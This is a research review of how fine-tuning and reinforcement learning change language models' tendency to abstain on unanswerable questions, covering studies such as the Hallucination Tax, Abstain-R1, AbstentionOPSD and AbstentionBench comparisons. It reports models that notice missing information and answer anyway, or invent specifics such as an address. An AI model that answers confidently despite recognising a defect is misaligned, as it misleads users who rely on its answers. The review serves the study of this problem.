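Shi, Wang and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the tendency to abstain survives fine-tuning. In the first, the fine-tuned model's abstention recovered sharply after only 60 steps of training on "I don't know" examples. This is weak evidence, because a model that never had the tendency might learn it just as quickly. The second test gives better evidence. They found neurons that mattered for abstention but little for the specialist task, restored their values from before fine-tuning, and adjusted them to work with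 the rest of the network. In the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA, this raised the average gap between abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions from 31 to 43 points, while accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 30.7% to 30.3%.

### Replaying facts and general instructions

Rehearsal also only partly protects stored facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model on synthetic biographies of 64,000 people and then fine-tuned it on new people. Its recall of the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Replaying the old biographies reduced the final loss and helped the model recover facts, but it didn't prevent the initial collapse.

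The attention patterns the researchers tracked barely changed during fine-tuning, and a simple network without attention gave similar results. The researchers therefore attribute the damage mainly to the feed-forward layers, where such models store associations. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' interference explanation.

Zucchet and colleagues' results only partly resemble Shen's. Each stored fact is a separate association, so replaying one person's birthplace does little to help the model remember another's. Abstention is a single behavior that applies to many questions, so a sample of abstentions might preserve it more easily. The model in Zucchet and colleagues' study also had not learned to abstain before fine-tuning. As soon as it began to learn facts about some people, it made overconfident predictions about people it had not been trained on.

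Developers can replay general instructions during fine-tuning to try to preserve a model's existing behavior, including abstention. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three chat models of about 4 billion parameters on new facts from technical documents and biomedical articles. Each training set had 9,600 questions, and the researchers excluded abstentions from it. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on five tests of general ability by an average of 28.1 points. The researchers also had each model answer 9,600 general instructions before fine-tuning, then trained it to match its original predictions on those answers while it learned the new facts. With this method, the average drop was 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

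They didn't measure abstention, and they note that the method is untested on abilities missing from the replayed data. No other study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have mixed general instructions into specialist training and counted abstentions. Still, two of their comparisons are useful for designing such a test.

First, when the training simply imitated replayed text, the average loss was 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 points with answers from the instruction dataset. If abstention behaves the same way, a developer should replay the model's own abstentions rather than a stock phrase. Second, applying the penalty to the specialist answers themselves barely helped. Accuracy on an instruction-following test still fell by 43 points, compared with about 3 points when the penalty applied to the model's answers to general instructions. Protection evidently depends on which texts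 the penalty covers. SEAT's penalty covers questions that the starting model can't answer, which are the ones where abstention matters.

*InstructReplay* also suggests that specialist data could suppress abstention by teaching a model to be brief, even if nothing in the data concerns what the model knows. The specialist answers averaged about 30 tokens, and after ordinary fine-tuning the median reply on the instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20. Shen's starting models usually abstained in several polite sentences, whereas the fully fine-tuned ones replied with a number or an address. But brevity can't be the whole explanation, because a Llama model fine-tuned on PISTOL with most of its weights frozen answered one unfamiliar question in a full sentence and still invented an address in Brussels.

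### The missing comparison with familiar facts

Every example in Shen's training data gave an answer, and every fact was unfamiliar to the model, so the experiment can't show which property caused abstention to fall to zero. The creation, erasure and unfamiliarity claims all predict a fall. Rehearsal doesn't identify the cause either, because it added abstentions without removing the unfamiliar facts. Its partial success shows that abstentions in the training data can counteract the effect, but not that their absence caused it.

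The fine-tuning data also discouraged abstention unusually strongly. In the examples that Shen and colleagues give, the starting models abstained on the questions, so each such item trained them out of the behavior that the test measured. Under the gradient rule for a fixed set of responses, training initially pushes against abstention 95 times as hard on a question where the model abstains with a probability of 95%, such as one about an invented contract, as on one where the probability is 1%, such as one about the capital of France. This suggests that training on familiar answers would reduce abstention much less, though it doesn't show how far either effect would spread to other questions.

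The models also memorized the new facts almost perfectly. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown items harmed recall mostly late in training, once the model had fitted them. Abstention might also decline mostly late in training, in which case stopping early would preserve more of it.

A cleaner experiment would train the same chat models on thousands of questions they already answer correctly, for as long as Shen and colleagues trained on new facts and with replies of similar length, and then test them on the same 187 questions. If the models still abstained, the unfamiliar answers in the original training would be the likely cause of the lost abstention. If abstention collapsed, training data that answers every question would be harmful even when the model knows every answer. No published study appears to include this comparison.

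Zucchet and colleagues ran a similar experiment on stored facts. They fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared only rarely in its original training, and it did not suddenly lose old knowledge. Its accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. This supports the view that new subjects cause the damage to recall, but the experiment didn't test abstention.

The nearest evidence on abstention comes from two of Becker and colleagues' training sets, the base model's own answers and the filtered answers. Both aimed to keep the targets within what the model knew, without adding abstentions. Abstention recall on three kinds of unanswerable question was:

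| Training targets | False premises | Invented concepts | Made-up nouns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers | 56.6% | 43.9% | 50.7% |
| Base model's own answers | 55.5% | 43.9% | 53.1% |
| Filtered answers | 59.1% | 37.7% | 61.7% |

Fine-tuning on more familiar answers didn't consistently produce more abstention. This is some evidence against the idea that unfamiliar claims are the only obstacle, though both methods sort known from unknown claims imperfectly. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning reduces trained abstention, or whether rehearsal prevents that, because the starting model was a base model that hadn't been trained to abstain.

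Whether the model already knew the claims it was trained on mattered more when the training set also contained abstentions. Becker and colleagues trained models on 302 abstentions and varied the share of known claims. The model whose claims were all known had the best F1 score on all three kinds of question, at 70% to 74%. When only half or none of the claims were known, abstention recall on invented concepts and made-up nouns fell back to about the level of ordinary fine-tuning, so the unfamiliar claims weakened abstention even on questions that nobody could answer.

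Luo, Wang and colleagues compared removing abstentions with replacing them in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more, to find the 2.5% of a fine-tuning set predicted to encourage abstention most. In one of these examples, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*, and the reply declines because she is fictional. Deleting the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects on abstention recall across four open models. Keeping the questions but rewriting the replies to encourage answering reduced recall more strongly, and the effect lasted longer.

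Deleting such a small share probably left other abstentions in the set, so this doesn't show what happens when there are none. But it suggests that leaving out abstentions does less harm than including definite answers to questions that call for abstention. An exam-based corpus lacks abstentions, but how many of its questions call for one depends on the starting model, because a question that one model can answer may be wholly unfamiliar to another.

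## Reinforcement learning on solvable problems only

Supervised fine-tuning on data where every question is answered never shows a model what happens when it abstains. Reinforcement learning lets the model try abstaining, but if every training problem has an answer, abstaining never earns a reward.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi and colleagues trained four models on about 40,000 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, then repeated the training with 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are chat models. The other two are base models, Qwen2.5 7B and the small mathematics specialist Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B. The reward rule and the number of training steps stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of unanswerable problems better than most of the supervised experiments do.

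OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions. Its instructions described five kinds of change, each with an example:

| Change | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Delete key information | A runner's parents pledge money for each kilometre of a race, but the length of the race is gone |
| Make key information ambiguous | "20 white pebbles" becomes "more than 20 white pebbles" |
| Add an unrealistic condition | A machine produces 30 cans of soda every 0 minutes |
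| Ask about something unrelated | Brittany, Alex and Jamy share some marbles, and the question is how many Johnson has |
| Delete the question | The problem gives two sisters' ages and ends with "How?" |

The model made whichever change suited a problem, and it could leave a problem unaltered. Two of the researchers reviewed 300 random samples and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's changes to be correct. The figure for GPT-4o was only 66.78%, and its failed versions were often still solvable or obviously broken. Checking whether a competition problem still has an answer can take mathematical work, and the two reviewers reached only moderate agreement even after discussing their disagreements (a Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Replacing 10% of the problems means replacing about 4,000, of which roughly 520 are probably faulty. If one of those is still solvable, a model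 that solves it gets no reward.

### How solvable problems wear abstention down

Before training, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct abstained on 30% of 600 unanswerable word problems from UMWP, a human-labelled test set. After reinforcement learning on solvable problems alone, it abstained on 8%. The other three models ended at 0% or 1%. Shi and colleagues call this drop in abstention the hallucination tax.

A simplified calculation shows where the pressure comes from. Suppose a model chooses among a fixed set of responses, abstains on a problem with probability a, and earns an average reward R on it. If abstaining earns r, raising the model's score for "abstain" changes its average reward at the rate

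a (r − R).

On a solvable problem r is 0, so the rate is −aR. If a model abstains 20% of the time and is right 50% of the time, the rate is −0.10, which makes abstaining less likely. On a problem the model never solves, R is 0, so the rate is also 0. In supervised fine-tuning, the rate would be −0.20 on both problems.

The unfamiliarity claim therefore doesn't easily explain this loss. The model gains nothing here by guessing on problems it can't solve, because a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero reward. The pressure to answer comes from problems the model solves at least sometimes, and it must have spread from those to problems with no answer, which is the spillover that the creation and erasure claims require. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, and an occasional lucky guess on a hard problem also counts as solving it. But this loss is still better evidence for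 spillover than the experiments with invented contracts and authors, where every training fact was new.

The loss occurred even though every prompt, in training and testing, included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Only that exact phrase in the answer box counted. A model that explained what was missing and then boxed something else scored zero, so the 30% at the start may be an underestimate.

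### Replacing a tenth of the problems

The next table compares training without unanswerable items and training with a 10% share:

| Model | Abstains, unanswerable word problems | Abstains, unanswerable factual questions | Correct, GSM8K | Correct, AMC23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
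| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Training on unanswerable items increased abstention by much more than training on solvable ones had reduced it. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct started at 30% and ended at 85%, so Shi and colleagues understate the change when they describe it as restoring abstention.

The five-point loss on GSM8K, 66 of 1,320 school problems, is probably real. The AMC23 results are harder to interpret because the test has only 40 competition problems, each attempted eight times. The small mathematics model lost ten points there although it had barely learned to abstain on mathematics, so over-abstention can hardly be the reason. The seven points lost by Qwen2.5 7B Instruct may partly be noise too. The 10% share lowered each model's average score across all five mathematics tests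 by between two and four points.

Shi and colleagues also give approximate abstention rates for the other shares, averaged over their three unanswerable test sets and read from curves recorded during training. Some of the low-share figures are well above the final rates in the previous table, so only the large differences matter:

| Model | 1% share | 10% | 30% | 50% | Accuracy on solvable problems |
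| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | below 20% | 80% | 95% | 95% | 55% with no unanswerable items, 45% at a 50% share |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 10–20% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% | 50–53% throughout |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 20–25% | about 75% | not given | 98% | 36% with no unanswerable items, 25% at a 50% share |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | about 15% | about 15% | 90% | 95% | about 49% up to a 30% share, 43% at 50% |

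A 1% share of unanswerable problems barely increased abstention in any model. The three larger models made most of their gains by 10%, and raising the share to 50% lowered accuracy by about ten points in two of them. The small specialist needed 30%. At that share, it abstained about as often as the others and still solved as many problems as before. A developer who had tested only the 10% share on this model would have concluded that it couldn't learn to abstain.

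### Does the lesson carry over to facts?

The models trained on unanswerable mathematics problems also abstained on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. On the 1,032 of these in the SelfAware dataset, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct abstained 9% of the time before this training and 99% after. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge.

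But a model that replied "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would score 100%, because Shi and colleagues didn't use SelfAware's answerable questions, of which there are 2,337 (Liang, Zhai and Kang, *Abstain-R1*, 2026). The five accuracy tests can't rule this out, because all of them are mathematical. The transfer result therefore shows that the behaviour spread beyond mathematics, but not that it was limited to unanswerable questions there.

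Liang and colleagues also report only the unanswerable half of SelfAware, but they tested both kinds of question elsewhere. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct partly on Shi and colleagues' mathematics problems, with these results:

| Test | "I don't know" on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 4.5% → 0.4% | 6.4% → 68.6% |
| Medicine | 5.0% → 11.0% | 0% → 53.0% |
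| World knowledge | 21.5% → 39.0% | 20.5% → 58.5% |
| PopQA (facts about people, places and things) | 8.6% → 12.0% | 35.8% → 60.6% |
| Carnatic music | 35.4% → 38.9% | 39.7% → 45.5% |

In mathematics, the model became better at both answering and abstaining. On world knowledge, it abstained more on answerable and unanswerable questions alike, and its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 42.5% to 37.0%. Training included neither PopQA nor the questions on Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. Abstention became more selective on PopQA but hardly changed on Carnatic music. So some selective abstention does transfer, at least in this model, but the amount varies a great deal. Testing only unanswerable questions would miss the loss of accuracy on answerable ones. An earlier stage of supervised training had also included medical and general-knowledge items, so the results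 for those subjects don't test transfer from mathematics alone.

None of these prompts was neutral. Liang and colleagues, like the others, told the model how to reply if it found a question unanswerable, which most users don't do.

### Abstaining and asking for what is missing

Rewarding "I don't know" doesn't check whether the model has found what is wrong with the problem. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The original problem states that the numbers start at 1, which makes the erased number 7. Without that condition, they could also run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. The model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The model trained with unanswerable items abstained, but its stated reason was that infinitely many combinations would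 work. Only a few can, because the numbers are positive and their average is fixed. The reward rule would still give this abstention full marks.

Abstain-R1, the model that Liang and colleagues built, was trained to abstain and then state or ask for the missing information. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples written by the larger model DeepSeek-V3, about half of them unanswerable. Reinforcement learning followed, with about 30% unanswerable problems. Besides a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

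- On an answerable problem, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" −1.
- On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earns 0.3, with another 0.7 if a small checking model finds that the clarification matches a reference. Any other reply earns 0.

On a mixed test of about 2,900 questions, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share on which it also correctly identified the defect rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 52.2% and 46.5%. OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether the defect was correctly identified, and it agreed with human labels in 86 of 100 cases.

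The starting figure of 9.4% looks suspiciously low, however. The same model replied "I don't know" to 18.8% of the *answerable* questions in that test, and it already abstained on 82.3% of SelfAware. It may have been pointing out defects in the questions in a form the scoring didn't recognize, in which case part of the gain came from better formatting.

Removing pieces of the recipe gives a more useful comparison:

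| Training | Correct on answerable | "I don't know" on answerable | Abstention recall | Correct clarification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full recipe | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No unanswerable data | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No supervised stage | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No penalty for "I don't know" on answerable problems | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

Without unanswerable data, the model nearly stopped abstaining, as Shi and colleagues' models did. But it also correctly answered ten more of every hundred answerable questions than the model trained with the full recipe. Liang and colleagues stress that Abstain-R1 is more accurate than its starting model (57.2% against 48.8%), but a developer choosing a training set would want to compare it with the same model trained on answerable questions only, and by that comparison its accuracy was much lower. A drop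 in wrong answers to answerable questions, from 32.0% to 22.4%, partly offset this loss.

The last row is also relevant to Shi and colleagues' results, because their rule did not penalize abstaining on solvable problems either. Leaving out that penalty raised over-abstention to 36.2% in Liang and colleagues' model. The supervised stage helped mainly with the clarifications. With reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to abstain but rarely gave the right reason.

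### One payphone problem

In November 2026, Li and Gu's *AbstentionOPSD* reported an even smaller intervention. They trained three Qwen3 reasoning models on a single problem, shortened from one about a payphone. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The problem asks for the cost of a 36-minute call and gives a reduced price of 20 cents a minute from the 17th minute on, but it doesn't give the price of the first 16 minutes.

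The method uses no rewards and no labels. The model in training receives only the problem and writes 32 attempts at each step. A frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher. It receives the same problem with a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. Training then reduces

L = (1/T) Σ KL(model given the problem ‖ teacher given the instruction and the problem),

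summed over the T tokens of each attempt, where KL is the KL divergence. After ten steps, the researchers tested the models on 340 solvable and 404 unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and science, without the instruction. Abstention recall was:

| Model | Starting model | With the instruction, no training | Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | Trained on the payphone problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
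| Qwen3 1.7B | 53.5% | 69.6% | 67.1% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.0% | 74.8% | 76.7% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.8% | 78.7% | 79.0% | 85.9% |

The 4B model's accuracy on solvable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and it abstained on 3.2% of them, up from none. Unlike the SelfAware result, this one includes a check for selectivity, which the two larger models passed well.

When Li and Gu restored the missing sentence and trained the 4B model on the solvable version, recall stayed at 45.8%. Training on a different solvable problem, about picking apples, raised it to 60.9%, so a gain doesn't require missing information, although prompts with missing information produced the largest gains. Even a request to answer "a general question", with no question attached, raised recall to 76.2%.

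The number of examples is a poor measure of how much a model has been taught, which helps explain why one problem succeeded where Shi and colleagues' 1% share, about 400 problems, failed. At that share, each training step included roughly ten attempts at unanswerable problems and more than a thousand at solvable ones, and the model was rewarded on an unanswerable problem only if it happened to abstain. Li and Gu's model made all 320 of its attempts on the problem with the missing price, and the teacher corrected every token.

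### Suppressed, unused or missing

The models must already have been able to find missing premises in history and physics, because ten updates on a payphone problem can't have taught them to. Their reasoning supports this. In one test item, John goes to physical therapy for six weeks at $125 per hour. The untrained 4B model wrote that the number and length of the sessions were missing, but also that "the problem is presented as solvable", and answered $750. It explicitly identified a defect in 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions and still answered 135 of those (42.7%). After training, it identified a defect in 356 and answered only 16 of those (4.5%). Probes trained on the starting model to detect unanswerable questions worked equally well before and after training.

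Other models show the same gap between recognizing a defect and acting on it. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave 11 models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters mathematics and programming questions that break a formal rule, such as one asking for the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. A single direction in the models' activations separated these from answerable questions with an average score of 0.94, where guessing would score 0.5. Pushing the activations along that direction made some of the models acknowledge the defect more often, and pushing them the opposite way made those models acknowledge it less often.

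In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) traced the conflict between answering and abstaining through the layers of ten models. They took the score of the most likely first word of an answer, subtracted that of the most likely first word of an abstention, and measured how much each part of the network contributed to the difference. Parts that favour answering act early, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. The models still leaned towards answering on 27% of unanswerable questions. A small classifier applied directly to the same parts was right about whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores were.

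These three studies don't show that training on solvable problems suppressed the ability, because they all began with finished models. Du and Hu also compared six base models with their instruction-trained versions and found that the direction for impossible questions was already nearly unrelated to the one behind safety refusal before instruction training. A base model may never have connected what it recognizes to what it writes, in which case "unused" is more accurate than "suppressed". Shi and colleagues' results partly fit both words, since training took Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 30% down to 8%, but the rise to 85% went far beyond the original 30%. Reinforcement learning may also damage the signal in some settings. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), a study of models that call tools wrongly, found that reinforcement learning for reasoning disproportionately degraded the internal representations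 linked to reliable tool use.

Li and Gu's 1.7B model gained the least and ended below what the instruction alone achieved. Its overall score peaked at 80.4% after four steps and fell to 73.1% after ten. Li and Gu attribute the decline to growing over-abstention, but the final model abstained on only 0.3% of solvable questions. The drop is too large to have come from solvable questions, so the model must have been losing its newly learned tendency to abstain on unanswerable ones, or failing to finish its reasoning about them.

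Shi and colleagues' mathematics specialist failed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable but succeeded at 30%, so a model of its size can do the task. It more likely failed at 10% because it almost never tried abstaining. On an unanswerable problem, abstaining earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so the push towards abstaining is a(1 − a), where a is the model's probability of abstaining. That push is about 0.001 for a model that abstains once in a thousand attempts, compared with 0.09 for one that abstains once in ten. At a 10% share, the run includes about 20,000 attempts at unanswerable problems, so a model that kept abstaining at a starting rate of one in a thousand would earn only about 20 rewards. Tripling the share triples the rewards and reduces the opposing pressure from solvable problems. It also raises the solve rate below which a model that can't yet tell the two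 kinds of problem apart gains from abstaining, from about 11% of solvable problems to about 43%.

Under this explanation, the small model need not have been able to recognize unanswerable problems before training. When they made up 30% of its training data, it saw about 12,000 of them, enough to learn the skill from scratch. Du and Hu found a usable signal in a model of 1.7 billion parameters, but a rule such as the domain of the cotangent is easier to check than whether a competition problem still has enough conditions to be solved. There is a strong case that models of 4 billion parameters or more already had the ability but didn't use it. Nobody has published a probe that would show whether this is also true of the specialist that most resembles a cheap, narrowly trained product, so a developer can't count on a handful of unanswerable items to get such a model to decline them.

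## Released specialist models compared with the models they were built from

Most specialist models in everyday use come from developers who never ran a controlled experiment on abstention. Many of these developers release the specialist openly, and the general model they started from is often public too. When both are public, anyone can give them the same questions and count how often each abstains. The two models share an architecture and most of their pretraining, which rules out many other explanations for a difference.

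Comparing a released specialist with the general model it was built from doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because developers usually change the questions, the training objective and the reply format at the same time. They may also have tried several versions and released the one with the best benchmark score, a choice that favours models that guess. Released pairs are therefore more useful for measuring how much abstention changes in practice than for explaining why it changes.

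### Two reasoning models

Kirichenko and colleagues tested two specialist models and the models they were built from on AbstentionBench, whose 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Both specialists are reasoning models, which their developers trained mainly to do better at mathematics and science. DeepSeek R1 Distill is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct trained on outputs from the larger model DeepSeek-R1, and s1.1 was built from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct.

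| Starting model → reasoning model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct → s1.1 | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |

The paper reports an average drop in abstention of 24%, which is the average of drops of 20 and 28 percentage points. The relative drops are larger, at 30% and 39% of the models' original abstention recall.

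Reasoning training sometimes reduced abstention without improving accuracy. Before this training, Llama 3.3 solved more than 97% of the answerable problems in two sets of school mathematics. Afterward, its accuracy was slightly lower on both sets, and its abstention recall had fallen substantially.

Two features of the test could exaggerate the drop. First, the researchers checked their automatic judge only on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. The judge was right 88% of the time. Random errors at that rate can't explain a 20-point drop, but errors that depend on a reply's style might explain some of it. The second feature is more worrying. The researchers inserted the words "Final Answer:" after s1.1's reasoning and used a similar trigger for DeepSeek, but gave the starting models no such cue. Because the cue encourages a model to give a number,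 part of the drop may come from the test itself.

Longer reasoning can also reduce abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit in steps from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall fell on one set of word problems and didn't improve on another. The model's weights didn't change, so training data can't directly explain the fall. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a study of instructions to robots, found that OpenAI's GPT 5.4 also abstained less at higher reasoning levels.

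OpenAI's o1 is an exception to this pattern. Its abstention recall on graduate-level science questions was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, and on school mathematics it hardly changed with effort. Over all 20 datasets its recall was 66%, close to the 69% of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare o1 with its starting model, but its score shows that a reasoning model can abstain about as often as a good chat model.

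### Tülu 3, stage by stage

The Tülu 3 models allow a finer comparison because their developers released a copy after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, both of which start from Llama 3.1 base models:

| Stage | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
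| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference optimization | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Preference optimization raised recall by ten points at both sizes. Supervised fine-tuning helped the larger model but barely changed the smaller one's average. The smaller model's recall improved on most kinds of unanswerable question but dropped sharply on questions whose context lacks a key detail, like the one about the dog with no recorded weight. On those questions, the final 8B model still did worse than the base model.

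Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that Tülu's training data contained few prompts with missing context. The data did contain other examples of abstention, including the training part of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline or question. AbstentionBench uses test questions from the same collection. So abstention improved on the kinds of question that resembled the training examples and fell on a kind that was apparently rare among them. If that reading is right, a developer can't protect every kind of abstention by adding examples of a few kinds.

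This explanation remains a guess, because nobody has retrained Tülu with the missing prompts added. The base model's starting recall is also hard to interpret, because base models often continue a text instead of answering it, and a judge may count some of those continuations as abstentions. Part of the apparent drop in recall may therefore not be a real loss of abstention.

The paper also describes a "surprising degradation" after reinforcement learning on mathematics and other checkable tasks. The average drop was two points at 8B and one point at 70B, which is too small to support a conclusion with this judge. The controlled experiments by Shi and colleagues are much stronger evidence that rewards for solvable problems can reduce abstention, although OLMo 3 7B abstained slightly more often after its reinforcement learning stage.

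The choice of starting model can matter almost as much as the later training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta built from the same base model as the small Tülu, had a recall of 66%, compared with 51% for the finished Tülu. The 15-point gap between these two general chat models is not much smaller than DeepSeek's loss.

### Reasoning models in 2026

Those models are now old. The broadest newer comparison is *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), which tested an instruction-tuned and a reasoning version from each of six model families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4. It used 500 items from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, which removes one quantity from school mathematics problems. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was.

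The instruction-tuned models did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, mostly because of four of the six model families. The reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training caused the change.

Their main statistic measures the gap between answering and abstaining, so it doesn't quite show that reasoning training reduced abstention. Suppose a model abstains on 70% of unanswerable questions both before and after reasoning training, while its accuracy on answerable ones rises from 60% to 85%. The gap moves from 10 points in favour of abstention to 15 points against it, with no change in abstention. Also, one version in a family is not always built from the other, since a developer may train both from the same base model. The result is consistent with the AbstentionBench pairs, but those pairs are better evidence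 that abstention itself fell.

The reasoning models usually identified what was missing, using at most about a quarter of their reasoning to do so, and then carried on, much as Li and Gu's Qwen3 models did.

For the strongest commercial models, only abstention rates are available, without matching rates for the models they were built from, so the figures can't show whether specialist training lowered abstention or whether it was never high. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* reports that frontier models abstained on 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information, while solving most of the complete ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* tested six models on 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction. The models abstained on 41.3% of instructions that named an object missing from the image, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to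 more than one object. Both papers date from May 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

Training a model to reason doesn't have to make it guess. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained small Qwen3 base models on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate value for abstaining. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the error rate was 79.1% when only correct answers were rewarded. The most cautious setting reduced it to 8.9%, while the share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model rewarded only for correct answers never abstained, it got about 21% of the problems right, while the most cautious model got about 18% right and abstained on about 73%.

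These problems all had answers, so the model abstained because its predicted chance of success was low, not because information was missing. Setting the reward values was not enough, because standard reinforcement learning algorithms sometimes produced a model that always abstained. Arora and colleagues avoided this by changing the objective so that training still strongly reinforces correct answers when the model very rarely produces them.

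### Scientific models

Results for models trained on scientific literature are more mixed. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including seven scientific models and the models they were built from. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph about each of 2,500 concepts, in fields from engineering to philosophy, and listed references to support it. All the concepts were real, so the benchmark, SciFactCheck, has no unanswerable questions and mainly measures factual errors.

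As a group, the scientific models were less reliable than the general models. Their median score for claims supported by a survey article was 0.632, compared with 0.667. Their wording was slightly more assertive, at 4.87 against 4.84 on a six-point scale. But their internal confidence, measured by the typical probability they gave their own tokens, was lower, at about 86% compared with 88%. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it.

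The individual pairs are more informative than the group medians. The first two score columns below are averages on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last one counts abstentions when the researchers asked for references:

| Starting model → scientific model | Supported claims | Valid references | Abstentions out of 2,500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | 1,223 → 91 |
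| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | 7 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | 5 → 21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | 1 → 230 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | 1 → 40 |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | 3 → 110 |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | 3 → 304 |

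Five of the seven scientific models abstained more often than their starting models, one abstained equally often and one less often. S1-Base 32B abstained on 12% of the requests, while Qwen3 32B almost never did. If specialist training always taught a model to answer, one would expect the scientific models to abstain less often than their starting models. Abstaining is also sensible here, because most of these models can't look anything up and they invent many of the references they give.

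The abstention counts include replies in which the software found no references, so some of the extra "abstentions" may be garbled lists. The one large fall, from 1,223 to 91, is just as doubtful, because SciTulu 7B tended to copy the two examples in the prompt and the researchers didn't count copying as abstention. It gave only 0.2 usable references per request on average. When asked for a paragraph instead of references, no scientific model abstained more than six times in 2,500.

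If a reply without references scores zero, as the formula for valid references implies, honest abstention also lowers that score. Abstention could explain about a third of the fall for S1-Base 32B, assuming the model abstained on typical requests. The rest must come from fewer or worse references.

The decline in valid references is the best-supported result. It occurred in all seven pairs, and the automatic check agreed with a manual check on 90% of 115 sampled references. The scores for supported claims are much weaker evidence. They matched human judgments on 61% of a sample of claims, barely better than chance given how often each label occurred (a kappa of 0.05).

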